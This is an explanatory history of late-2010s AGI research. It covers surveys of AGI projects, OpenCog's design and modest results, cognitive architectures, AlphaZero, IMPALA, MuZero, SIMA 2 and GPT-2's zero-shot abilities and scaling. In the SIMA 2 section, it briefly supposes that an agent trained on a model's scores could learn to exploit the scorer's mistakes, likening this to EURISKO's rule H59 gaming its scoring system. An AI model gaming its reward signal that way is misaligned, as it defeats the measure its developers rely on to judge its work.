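The researchers who automated network design in the late 2010s were mostly improving narrow AI. A smaller community was openly trying to build a machine with general ability. It had its own society, journal and conference series, and many of its members worked on cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs that combine memory, reasoning, learning and action in one program. Many were also early in their careers. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, 11 of the respondents at the 2009 conference were academics, six of them doctoral students.

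### Counting the projects

In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, tried to list every active AGI project and found 45 in 30 countries. He searched the web, 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal and seven years of conference proceedings.

Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, which now included GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies. Using the new methods, the team found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the field had barely grown.

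Both surveys used Baum's definition of AGI as AI that can reason across many domains. To be included in 2020, a project had to call its work AGI or be trying to build something that others would call AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also needed a public sign of activity in the previous three years. The team treated brain emulation as a kind of AGI, so the list includes Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project alongside AERA. The team left out another 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

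| | Active in 2017 (70 projects) | Active in 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Institution** | | |
| Private company | 32 | 39 |
| University | 21 | 15 |
| Publicly traded company | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 7 |
| **Stated goal** | | |
| Benefiting humanity | 33 | 38 |
| Advancing knowledge | 28 | 26 |
| None found | 17 | 18 |
| **Approximate full-time staff** | | |
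| Up to 15 | 49 | 53 |
| 15 to 50 | 17 | 15 |
| 50 or more | 4 | 4 |

The 2017 column uses the later reconstruction, not Baum's original count of 45. Some projects had more than one type of institution or goal, and the table omits the rarer goals. Of the 72 projects in 2020, 32 were based mainly in the United States, five in China and four in the United Kingdom. No other country had more than three. The four largest projects were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI.

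The projects' stated goals are weak evidence of their actual goals. Companies ran 45 of the projects in 2020, but only three projects listed profit as a goal.

The surveys also left out deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, unless a project explicitly aimed at AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that there was too much of this work to examine project by project, and that experts disagreed about whether it could lead to AGI. They classed Google Brain as mainly narrow AI, although researchers there helped invent the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The surveys are therefore more useful for identifying projects that said they were building AGI than for judging which research might lead to it.

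### Could a project have succeeded in secret?

Neither survey could establish that nobody had built an AGI. Baum and his colleagues relied on public information and did not test any systems. They used a project's size as a rough proxy for its ability to build AGI, and warned that this could be misleading.

Kimera, an Oregon company on the list, claimed in 2016 that its program Nigel was "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology". Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a description of Nigel as a personal assistant similar to Apple's Siri, and they found no published code. They listed Kimera with the other projects and still wrote about AGI as something nobody had built. Without evidence that outsiders could check, Kimera's announcement was not a clear success.

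A real success might have stayed hidden. The team found six projects already running in 2017 that became publicly visible only later, and they thought about six more might be hidden in 2020. This estimate is based on projects that eventually went public, so the true number could be higher.

Military work is even harder to count. Nine of the 72 projects had known military connections, mostly through funding for basic research. The team found no sign that any armed force was pursuing AGI for a major strategic purpose, but a classified programme would probably leave no public evidence.

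They had also searched mainly in English. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, later examined papers that Chinese scientists published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022, and found a significant body of research on technologies that could lead to AGI. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes a "near absence" of data-driven Western studies of the subject, especially ones using Chinese-language sources.

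A hidden success still seems unlikely, although 34 of the 72 projects published no code. An unfinished program is easy to keep private, but a working AGI could have done many kinds of paid work. To keep it secret, its owner would have had to leave most of that work undone or hide where the results came from, while other companies sold weaker systems.

### How OpenCog was meant to work

OpenCog was one of the most ambitious openly developed AGI projects. Its leader, Ben Goertzel, had co-edited the 2007 book that helped establish AGI as a field. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the project to Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run many cooperating programs across the internet. Webmind's successor, Novamente, had a more centralized design, and in 2008 the team released much of Novamente's code as OpenCog.

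OpenCog is built around a shared store of knowledge called the Atomspace. It is a graph whose nodes stand for things or ideas and whose links stand for relations between them. A link can connect to another link, which ordinary graphs do not allow. To store "Ann believes that Tom is a cat", the program can make one link for "Tom is a cat" and another that connects Ann to that link. Nodes and links can also carry numbers, such as a probability.

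Several programs work on the Atomspace at once. One of them, Probabilistic Logic Networks, reasons from uncertain statements. Suppose a virtual dog wants to know whether an object on the grass (A) is light enough to carry (C), and it has statistics about toys (B). It can estimate:

P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not B | A) × P(C | not B)

If 80% of objects on the grass are toys, and the dog could carry 90% of toys but only 10% of other things, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. This assumes that once the dog knows whether something is a toy, its being on the grass gives no further clue to its weight.

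A second program, MOSES, writes small programs by artificial evolution. It might develop a routine for fetching a ball. A third, ECAN, allocates attention by giving each item in the Atomspace an importance score, which rises when the item proves useful and spreads to connected items. The system can then devote its limited computing time to the most important items.

None of these methods was likely to produce general ability on its own. A reasoning program can draw endless useless conclusions, and an evolutionary search has far too many programs to try. Goertzel's central claim was that the methods would help one another, which he called cognitive synergy. For example, the reasoning program might predict which variants of the fetching routine were worth testing.

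Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, gave a mathematical account of a process being "stuck" and defined synergy as the ability of processes to help each other when this happens. He linked it to an inequality between the costs of different routes to a solution. In simplified form, two processes have synergy on a problem if:

cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it in the other process + cost of translating the answer back < cost of solving it directly

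In a simple example, one process needs 100 units of effort to solve a problem directly and another needs 30. If translating between them takes 5 units each way, using the second process takes 40 in total and is worthwhile. If translation takes 40 each way, the total is 110, and using the second process slows the system down. OpenCog's prospects depended on how often real problems are like the first case, which the definition does not show.

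OpenCog's developers also had to design how its parts would work together. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel compares designing a framework like OpenCog to specializing a very general program "by hand", because no automatic tool could handle the complexity.

### Timetables and results

A copy of OpenCog's *Roadmap* gives a first milestone of 15 July 2011, in time for that year's AGI conference at Google. The team planned to show a game character learning from a human player about a simple world of blocks. A longer timetable on the project's website put "Full-On Human Level AGI" between 2019 and 2021.

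The results were much more modest. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) lists a virtual dog, built with Novamente, that played fetch, and a program based on OpenCog's design that sorted documents by their authors and citations. Goertzel and colleagues themselves describe Novamente's results as research papers and "limited practical deployments", especially in language and signal processing.

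In an undated interview with Emerj, a technology publication, Goertzel said the challenge for the next year to 18 months was to make OpenCog's components work effectively as one system for controlling an agent. The team had not yet achieved this integration, which was supposed to produce general ability.

Fitzgerald and colleagues put OpenCog in a category of roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff, which was small but larger than most projects on the 2020 list. Goertzel also led SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI programs that launched in 2017 and used OpenCog's technology. It was built on a blockchain, the kind of shared record that supports cryptocurrencies. In a 2023 talk, he joked that his current project "would be a far better funded project" if he had thought of inventing a cryptocurrency in the 1990s.

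### Starting again with Hyperon

OpenCog's software was hard to use and did not scale well. When two developers connected it to Torch, a toolkit for neural networks, they found that OpenCog was considerably slower than modern neural-network software, particularly on graphics processors. Around 2020 the team decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as OpenCog Hyperon. The team had once expected to reach human-level AGI around that time.

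Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa, whose basic operation is matching patterns. If the Atomspace contains "Sophia is a robot", a program can search for "x is a robot" and get "Sophia". The Atomspace also stores MeTTa programs, so a program can find and rewrite parts of other programs, or of itself, the same way it handles facts.

This makes Hyperon a possible basis for a seed AI as well as an AGI. But it would also need a good source of changes, which EURISKO lacked and MeTTa alone does not provide.

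In October 2023 Goertzel and colleagues described Hyperon as "in-progress". Programmers could already run MeTTa code, and the team had written a formal description of the language. But they still had to write efficient software for checking MeTTa's more complex kinds of data, and they discussed early demonstrations only as possibilities. In 2024 *ActPC-Chem* proposed a new learning method as a potential core for Hyperon, so basic parts of the design were still undecided.

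### What other cognitive architectures did

Other projects had records similar to OpenCog's. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that researchers had created about 300 cognitive architectures, and reviewed 84 that had a working version and at least one practical use. Only a few explicitly aimed at AGI. These included Soar, which dates from the early 1980s and chooses actions using if-then rules, and ACT-R, a theory of human thought that researchers can run as a computer model.

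The two reviewers found more than 900 projects that used these architectures. Over a third simulated psychological experiments to check whether a model remembered, paid attention or made decisions as people do. Almost a quarter involved robots, often in simplified surroundings. Some teams put barcodes on objects so that a robot could recognize them, or used plush toys because they were easier to grip. Other projects played games or modelled people at work. Soar, for example, simulated pilots in large military exercises.

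Many of these applications were useful, but few tested general ability. Most architectures needed a separate model, different settings or a new store of knowledge for each task. A long list of applications could therefore make an architecture look general even if no single program could do them all. Kotseruba and Tsotsos name one architecture, SPA, that could do eight unrelated tasks without being reset. This shows breadth, but it does not show that SPA could handle unfamiliar tasks.

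None of the 84 came close to showing even the limited set of abilities the review covered. Almost half had no vision.

### Explanations for the lack of results

Small teams partly explain the lack of clear success. About three-quarters of the projects on the 2020 list had no more than 15 or so full-time staff, and they divided their efforts among many incompatible designs. The projects in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's sample were about 15 years old on average, and assembling even the basic components took years. But team size cannot be the only reason, since the Human Brain Project had far more people and money and also missed its central aim.

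Hand-built knowledge is a better explanation for Cyc's lack of clear success than for OpenCog's. Cyc is a huge collection of facts and rules that Lenat started in 1984 after his work on EURISKO. Goertzel wanted OpenCog to learn, because he had long thought it "absurd" to type in everything a human-like mind needs to know. But people still designed how OpenCog represented knowledge and how its parts were connected, and the system had little ability to correct those choices if they were wrong.

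The lack of a common benchmark made it hard to find out which designs were working. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between rods, was the only psychological task that several architectures had attempted, and they did not use the same human data. The code had been published for only about a third of the architectures. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, 2012) proposed seven scenarios as milestones, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most work on such broad tests remained theoretical. A shared test might have led researchers to abandon weak designs sooner, though it would not have made any of the systems more capable.

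The remaining possibility is that the approach was wrong. In 2016, Kotseruba and Tsotsos already saw a large gap between cognitive architectures and the best specialized AI, which matched or exceeded people at tasks such as recognizing faces. Since then, the systems with the widest range of abilities have been large neural networks, which learn most of their knowledge and skills from huge amounts of data without a designer specifying them. This is strong evidence that broad competence did not require researchers to design a separate component for each mental ability, but it does not show that a design like OpenCog's could never work.

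Goertzel and his collaborators reply that nobody has properly tried the approach. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu described architectures of this kind as "partially implemented and inadequately tested", and proposed using one design for many tasks at once, from robotics to proving theorems. Goertzel and colleagues argued in 2023 that human-level AGI "will defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", a category in which they included language models.

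The first part of the reply is fair, because a slow and partly integrated program was a poor test of cognitive synergy. But Goertzel's team had worked on OpenCog and its predecessors for more than 20 years, so the difficulty of integrating the parts is evidence against the approach. The argument about language models has weakened since 2023, because these models have taken on a growing share of AI research. Hyperon's developers could test their claim more directly by giving the system a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, first with its components sharing information and then with each working alone. If cognitive synergy is as important as Goertzel believes, the connected version should do far better.

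## AlphaZero: one learning method, a separate player for each game

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, relied much more on a single learning process than OpenCog, whose developers designed separate components for reasoning, learning and attention. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) well enough to beat a champion program in each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues announced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and published fuller results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018).

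AlphaZero grew out of a series of Go programs. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Go's rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from eight versions of every position. AlphaZero dropped this trick because it does not work in chess, where pawns only move forward.

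### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For each position, the network gives a probability for each move and estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network's parameters start out random, so its first games are random too.

During training, the program runs 800 simulations before each move. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. At every step along the way, the search picks the move with the highest total of:

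Q + C × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, n is how many times it has tried the move, and N is how many times it has tried any move from that position. C is about 1.25, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which reused the search. Suppose the search has tried move A 96 times and move B four times. A has a Q of 0.5 and a p of 0.8, while B has a Q of 0.3 and a p of 0.2. A's total is about 0.60 and B's is 0.80, so the search tries B next, although A looks better so far. If B's Q stays low, its total soon falls below A's.

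The search then turns its counts into new probabilities, π. A move that it tried in 640 of the 800 simulations gets a π of 0.8. These are usually better than the network's own probabilities because they take account of what could happen next. The program chooses its move using π, plays both sides to the end of the game, and records the result, z, as −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

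l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. For a position the network valued at 0.4, the penalty is 0.36 if the player went on to win and 1.96 if the player lost.

The second term, which adds up π log p over all the moves, penalizes the network when its probabilities differ from the search's. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 but the network gives each 0.5, this term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network also gives 0.8 and 0.2. The third term discourages large values of θ, which helps keep the network from memorizing its games, and the constant c sets the weight of this term.

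The second term also eases a common problem in reinforcement learning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told VentureBeat that rewards tend to be "wimpy" because they are rare and carry little information. A chess game has only one result, but AlphaZero's search gives the network something to learn from at every move.

AlphaZero's training was a feedback loop in which a better network improved the search, and the search then produced better examples for training the network. In that respect AlphaZero came closer to recursive self-improvement than neural architecture search did. But the loop improved only its play at one game, and it could not change the learning method, which AlphaZero's designers had fixed.

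### The results

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Result for AlphaZero | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% | Won 61% |

The training times are short only because DeepMind used so much hardware. It generated the practice games on 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, and trained the network on 16 newer ones. A single TPU would have taken about five years to generate the chess games and 178 years to generate the Go games.

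Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero took 57% of the points against Stockfish. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves, as well as matches that started from common human openings. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so an exactly fair match was impossible. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so faster hardware is unlikely to explain the whole result. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

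Before AlphaZero, Stockfish was strong at chess but depended on knowledge of the game that people had built in over many years, while general programs, designed to play many different games, were comparatively weak. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero was the first to show that a program could be "general *and* strong".

### A general method is not a general agent

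"General" here describes the method. DeepMind used the same network design, the same search and almost all the same settings for the three games, but it trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. Nothing learned from chess carried over to shogi, although the games are related.

AlphaZero was a fairly general learning method because it could learn different games when trained on each one. It produced three narrow agents, one each for chess, shogi and Go. A general agent would be a single trained system that could do many tasks and use what it learned from some of them to handle others.

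In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) pointed out that a person who knows Go can play on a board of a different size, try to lose on purpose, or say whether there are more black stones than white. AlphaZero could not answer questions about the stones, and it might have needed to restart training for a new board or goal. Marcus also disputed DeepMind's description of its programs as starting from a blank slate, because people had supplied the rules, the board layout and the tree search.

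The distinction would matter less if learning were cheap. A method that could learn any task in an hour, from whatever information was at hand, would in practice be a general agent, because it could train itself whenever something new came up. AlphaZero's method was far from this because it needed three things that most tasks do not provide:

- **Exact rules.** The search has to know what position follows each move and when the game is over. A doctor has no such rules for how a patient will respond to a drug.
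- **Unlimited practice.** AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. A robot that needed as many attempts at a one-minute task would take 84 years.
- **A clear winner.** Every finished game has a result that a program can calculate. No program can calculate whether a company has chosen a good strategy, at least not until years later.

In *AlphaZero*, the DeepMind post that announced the final results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed at "even slightly modified tasks". They called AlphaZero an important step towards overcoming this because one algorithm had mastered three games. That is a good argument about the method, but the failures they described occurred in trained systems, and they had not shown that AlphaZero's trained networks were any less prone to them.

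The company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was more cautious. VentureBeat (2018) reported that he called AlphaZero "a stepping stone for us all the way to general AI" at a press briefing that month, but he told the site in an interview, "There's still much further to go." He said board games were "quite easy in some ways" because it is so clear how one position leads to the next, and that nobody had a system that could efficiently transfer knowledge from one domain to another. Human-level AI would also need concepts, language and the ability to imagine future situations, he said. By May 2023 he thought human-level AI might be only a few years away, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*.

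### IMPALA: one network for 57 games

Another DeepMind team had already tried to train a single agent for many tasks. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) described a system of the same name, in which many copies of an agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. They trained one network on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. The network played each game for 200 million frames, or 11.4 billion in total, without being told which game it was playing.

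Researchers usually put Atari scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. The team also trained a separate network for each game. They made the same comparison on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, such as finding a way through a maze.

| | One network for all tasks | A separate network for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, median score | 59.7% | 191.8% |
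| Atari, mean score | 176.9% | 957.6% |
| DMLab-30, mean score with each task capped at 100% | 46.5% | 44.5% |

The median is a better guide than the mean for Atari, because a few very high scores pull up the mean. In half of the games, the single network closed less than 60% of the gap between random play and the human tester's score. It did much worse than the separate networks, even though it had the advantage of settings that the team adjusted automatically during training, while theirs stayed fixed. This may be partly because it had fewer than two million adjustable numbers for all 57 games, while each separate network had only one game to learn.

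On DMLab-30 the single network scored about two points higher than the separate networks when neither used automatic adjustment. The team emphasized the single network's score of 49.4%, which it reached with automatic adjustment. Espeholt and colleagues found that learning some tasks helped with others, especially those involving language or laser tag. The DMLab tasks share a world and a way of moving, whereas Atari games have little in common, which probably explains why sharing a network helped on DMLab-30 but hurt on Atari.

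IMPALA's agent played a wider range of games than any of AlphaZero's players, but it was weaker, and it had trained on all 57 of its Atari games. Its Atari score therefore does not show how well it would have played a game it had not trained on.

### MuZero: learning without the rules

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, removed the first of the three requirements. AlphaZero had used the rules during its search to work out the next position, to rule out illegal moves and to recognize the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three uses with a model that MuZero learned for itself. It has three parts:

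1. One part turns what the program sees, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A third part takes a hidden state and predicts the move probabilities and the value, as AlphaZero's network did.

The hidden state does not have to look like the board. The model is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards, so the hidden state can leave out details that do not affect these, such as a decorative background.

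MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the exact rules even when the search lasted 100 times longer than in training. MuZero still received the legal moves for the current position and the result at the end of each game.

The same method also set a record on the 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041%. This weakens one of Marcus's arguments. He had expected a program that could play both board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than the separate programs had. MuZero did need a tree search, which DeepMind's early Atari program had lacked, but it needed less built-in knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero.

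DeepMind still trained a separate MuZero network for each game, so MuZero's median score of 2,041% is comparable with the scores of IMPALA's specialist agents, not with the 59.7% of IMPALA's single multi-game agent. MuZero also still needed about 20 billion frames of practice per Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version that learned more from each frame needed 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and had a median score of 731%. Both versions needed games with a score or a winner.

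### Reinforcement learning with language models

The agents of the 2010s usually started with random weights and learned everything from their tasks. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team writes that agents trained from scratch "largely failed to generalize" beyond their training. Researchers later started from networks trained on large collections of images and text. Such a network can recognize a door or an axe before its first game, which provides some of the transfer that Hassabis had found missing.

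Researchers can also apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has already learned from text. In a common form, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that passed more likely. Zoph and Le trained their controller on the same principle, but a single language model can practise mathematics, programming and many other subjects, and keep the skills in one network.

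This approach still depends on a clear result. A proof checker can test a proof as strictly as the rules of chess determine who won a game, which is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Progress is much harder without such a strict test, as the tests of research agents showed.

SIMA 2 combines both lines of work. It is a version of Gemini that plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image alone, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team first trained it to imitate recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point, an instruction such as "gather wood", and a program to check whether the agent had succeeded.

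In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its 2024 predecessor and came close to human players, though it was still weaker at combat and gathering resources. The team also tested it on games left out of its game training, including Minecraft, which Gemini's training data probably covered extensively, and ASKA, a Viking survival game. ASKA was first released in 2024, so it is a better test of how the agent handles something new. SIMA 2 could complete some tasks in unfamiliar worlds, including realistic scenes that another AI model generated as it played.

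The team also let SIMA 2 practise in new worlds without human demonstrations. One Gemini model invented tasks, another scored the agent's attempts, and SIMA 2 learned new skills from the scores. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks that have no exact test of success, but a model's judgement is less reliable than the rules of chess. An agent trained this way could learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, as rule H59 in EURISKO exploited that program's scoring system.

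## GPT-2: a language model that attempted tasks it was not trained for

SIMA 2 was built on a language model, but few people saw language models as a route to general ability when AlphaZero appeared. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network trained only to predict the next word of a text. Without further training, GPT-2 could attempt to translate, summarize and answer questions about a story, though it did much of this poorly. Its successors became the AI systems with the widest range of abilities, so GPT-2 turned out to be the most important result of the late 2010s for AGI.

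### Learning tasks by predicting text

A language model works out the probability of a text by taking its parts in order. The parts, called tokens, are usually words or pieces of words. If the tokens are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, then:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.01. The training program then applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 0.1 if that word is "Paris" and 4.6 if it is "Lyon". The program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens (words or parts of words). To write a text, the model chooses a likely token, adds it to the end and predicts again.

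In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict varied text would start to learn tasks nobody had specified. One web page in their training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A model that can translate the word is more likely to predict it. Web pages also contain questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a model that gets better at predicting all of them has to learn several skills.

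They also had a more formal argument. A system that does many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), and the task, input and output can all be written as text, such as an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version. Training a model specifically to translate would penalize its errors on the French words. Next-word training penalizes the same errors, along with those on every other word. A model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would therefore also predict the translations as well as possible.

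That holds for a perfect predictor, but a real model has limited capacity and may use most of it on other things. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples. They needed a large model and a lot of text to find out how well the idea could work.

The researchers collected training text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that other users had rated well. The collection held just over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They then trained transformers of four sizes and named the largest GPT-2. It had about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

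### What GPT-2 could do

A zero-shot test asks a model to attempt a task with no training examples of that task. Radford and colleagues first tested how well GPT-2 predicted text from eight standard datasets. Other researchers had usually trained a model on each dataset before testing it. Without this training, GPT-2 still set records on seven of the eight. The exception was a dataset whose makers had shuffled the sentences, so earlier sentences did not help predict later ones.

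Its results on other language tasks were much more uneven.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% for the previous best system, over 92% for people |
| Answering questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 89 for people |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
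| Summarizing news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |
| Answering factual questions from memory (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that could look up documents |

The scores without a percentage sign measure how closely the wording matches answers, translations or summaries written by people, on scales that run to 100.

GPT-2's result on CoQA was the most impressive of these. It matched or beat three of four earlier systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 questions and answers that people had collected for the purpose. But it often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

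Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarize articles by adding "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short version of a long text. Without this hint, the summaries' score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so GPT-2 had learned that a summary should follow the phrase. But even with the hint, its summaries scored hardly better than random sentences, and copying the first three sentences of each article would have scored 31.6.

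The translation result surprised the team, who had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, or one part in 4,000. GPT-2 did much worse at translating English into French, scoring 5, presumably because its training data contained so little French.

Calling GPT-2's translation and factual question answering "zero-shot" was slightly generous, because the team put a few solved examples in the text before the one GPT-2 had to complete. The examples showed the model what the task was, but they didn't change its parameters, so it still had no training on the task. The factual questions were also hard for people. Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, got 14 out of 100 right.

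The team checked whether GPT-2 had memorized the tests. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in the test texts also appeared in GPT-2's training data, compared with 5.9% that appeared in the tests' own training sets. On LAMBADA, a test where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, leaving out every example with any overlap lowered the score only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

GPT-2's developers wrote that its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" in practice. But GPT-2 had not been trained for any of the tasks it was tested on, whereas IMPALA's single network had trained on all 57 of its Atari games. GPT-2 went further than the other systems of its time towards handling tasks its developers had not prepared it for, although only with text, and mostly on tasks that people already demonstrate on the web.

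### Scores rose with size

The best clue to what would follow was the comparison between the four models, which had the same design and training data.

| Parameters | LAMBADA, last word correct | LAMBADA, perplexity | News text, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 15.6 | 47.3 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 10.9 | 40.3 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 8.6 | 35.8 |

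Every increase in model size improved the results on these tests (lower perplexity is better). On factual questions, GPT-2 gave 5.3 times as many correct answers as the smallest model. The largest model's predictions were still improving when the team stopped training, so it had not learned everything it could from its 40 gigabytes of text.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, predicted that scores would rise further with more computing power and data. That October, co-founder Ilya Sutskever made a stronger claim: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things."

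The results also allowed a less optimistic reading. On LAMBADA, each doubling in size added about six percentage points between the two smallest models, about four between the middle two, and about three between the two largest. Someone who extended that pattern could have expected the gains to run out well before language models became useful. Four models were too few to show whether the pattern would continue, and nobody had yet trained a model a hundred times larger.

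### How people read GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI expected language models to be useful for writing assistants and better chatbots, but worried that people would also use them for misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. In February it released only the smallest model. It called this decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other groups could build such a model. The 345-million-parameter version followed in May, while selected partners got access to the two larger ones. Wikipedia's *GPT-2* dates the release of the full model to 5 November 2019. People now use language models for all the purposes OpenAI listed, though GPT-2 itself was probably too unreliable to do much harm.

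In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander discussed GPT-2's continuation of a battle scene with Legolas and Gimli from *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-2 brought in other characters from the book and had the heroes win. But it also dropped characters for no reason, moved suddenly to a conversation about hobbits, and seemed inconsistent about whether there was one Ring or two. Alexander compared this to a dream. He described the brain, like GPT-2, as a prediction machine, and suggested that GPT-2's mistakes might be "just what bad prediction machines sound like". If so, a stronger machine of the same kind should make fewer of them.

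Readers could easily miss such mistakes. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin examined line by line a news story about the discovery of unicorns, one of the samples OpenAI had showcased. The unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

The forum post *Implications of GPT-2* suggested that a later version might imitate AI safety researchers well enough to help solve the problem they were working on, but someone who replied doubted that GPT-2 was a step towards passing even a strict test of conversation.

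Gary Marcus, who had also criticized the claims made for AlphaZero, wrote the most detailed case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He praised its ability to write fluently and stick to a topic without rules written by engineers, but he thought it did not understand what it wrote. When his prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When the prompt put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. It correctly continued "I grew up in Rome" by saying the speaker was fluent in Italian, but it described someone from Hamburg as fluent in English and someone from Mykonos as fluent in Creole.

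Sutskever had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that "prediction does not equal understanding". He argued that an audience understands Shakespeare comparing someone to a summer's day without having predicted the words, and that understanding depends on keeping track of objects and events, such as how many trophies are on the table.

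This is a good account of human comprehension, but it doesn't refute Sutskever. People can understand a sentence they did not predict, but a machine might still have to keep track of the trophies to predict the total reliably. Marcus had shown that GPT-2 did not do this, which left open whether a larger model trained the same way would.

Marcus called GPT-2 a "monumental experiment" in learning almost everything from data, said that the experiment had so far failed, and argued for trying something else. A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed a hybrid approach that would combine learning with built-in knowledge, reasoning and explicit models of the world.

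### Scaling laws and GPT-3

OpenAI kept to the same approach and measured it more carefully. In January 2020 its researchers published what they called scaling laws. If N is the number of parameters, and neither data nor training time runs short, the average prediction penalty L falls roughly as:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

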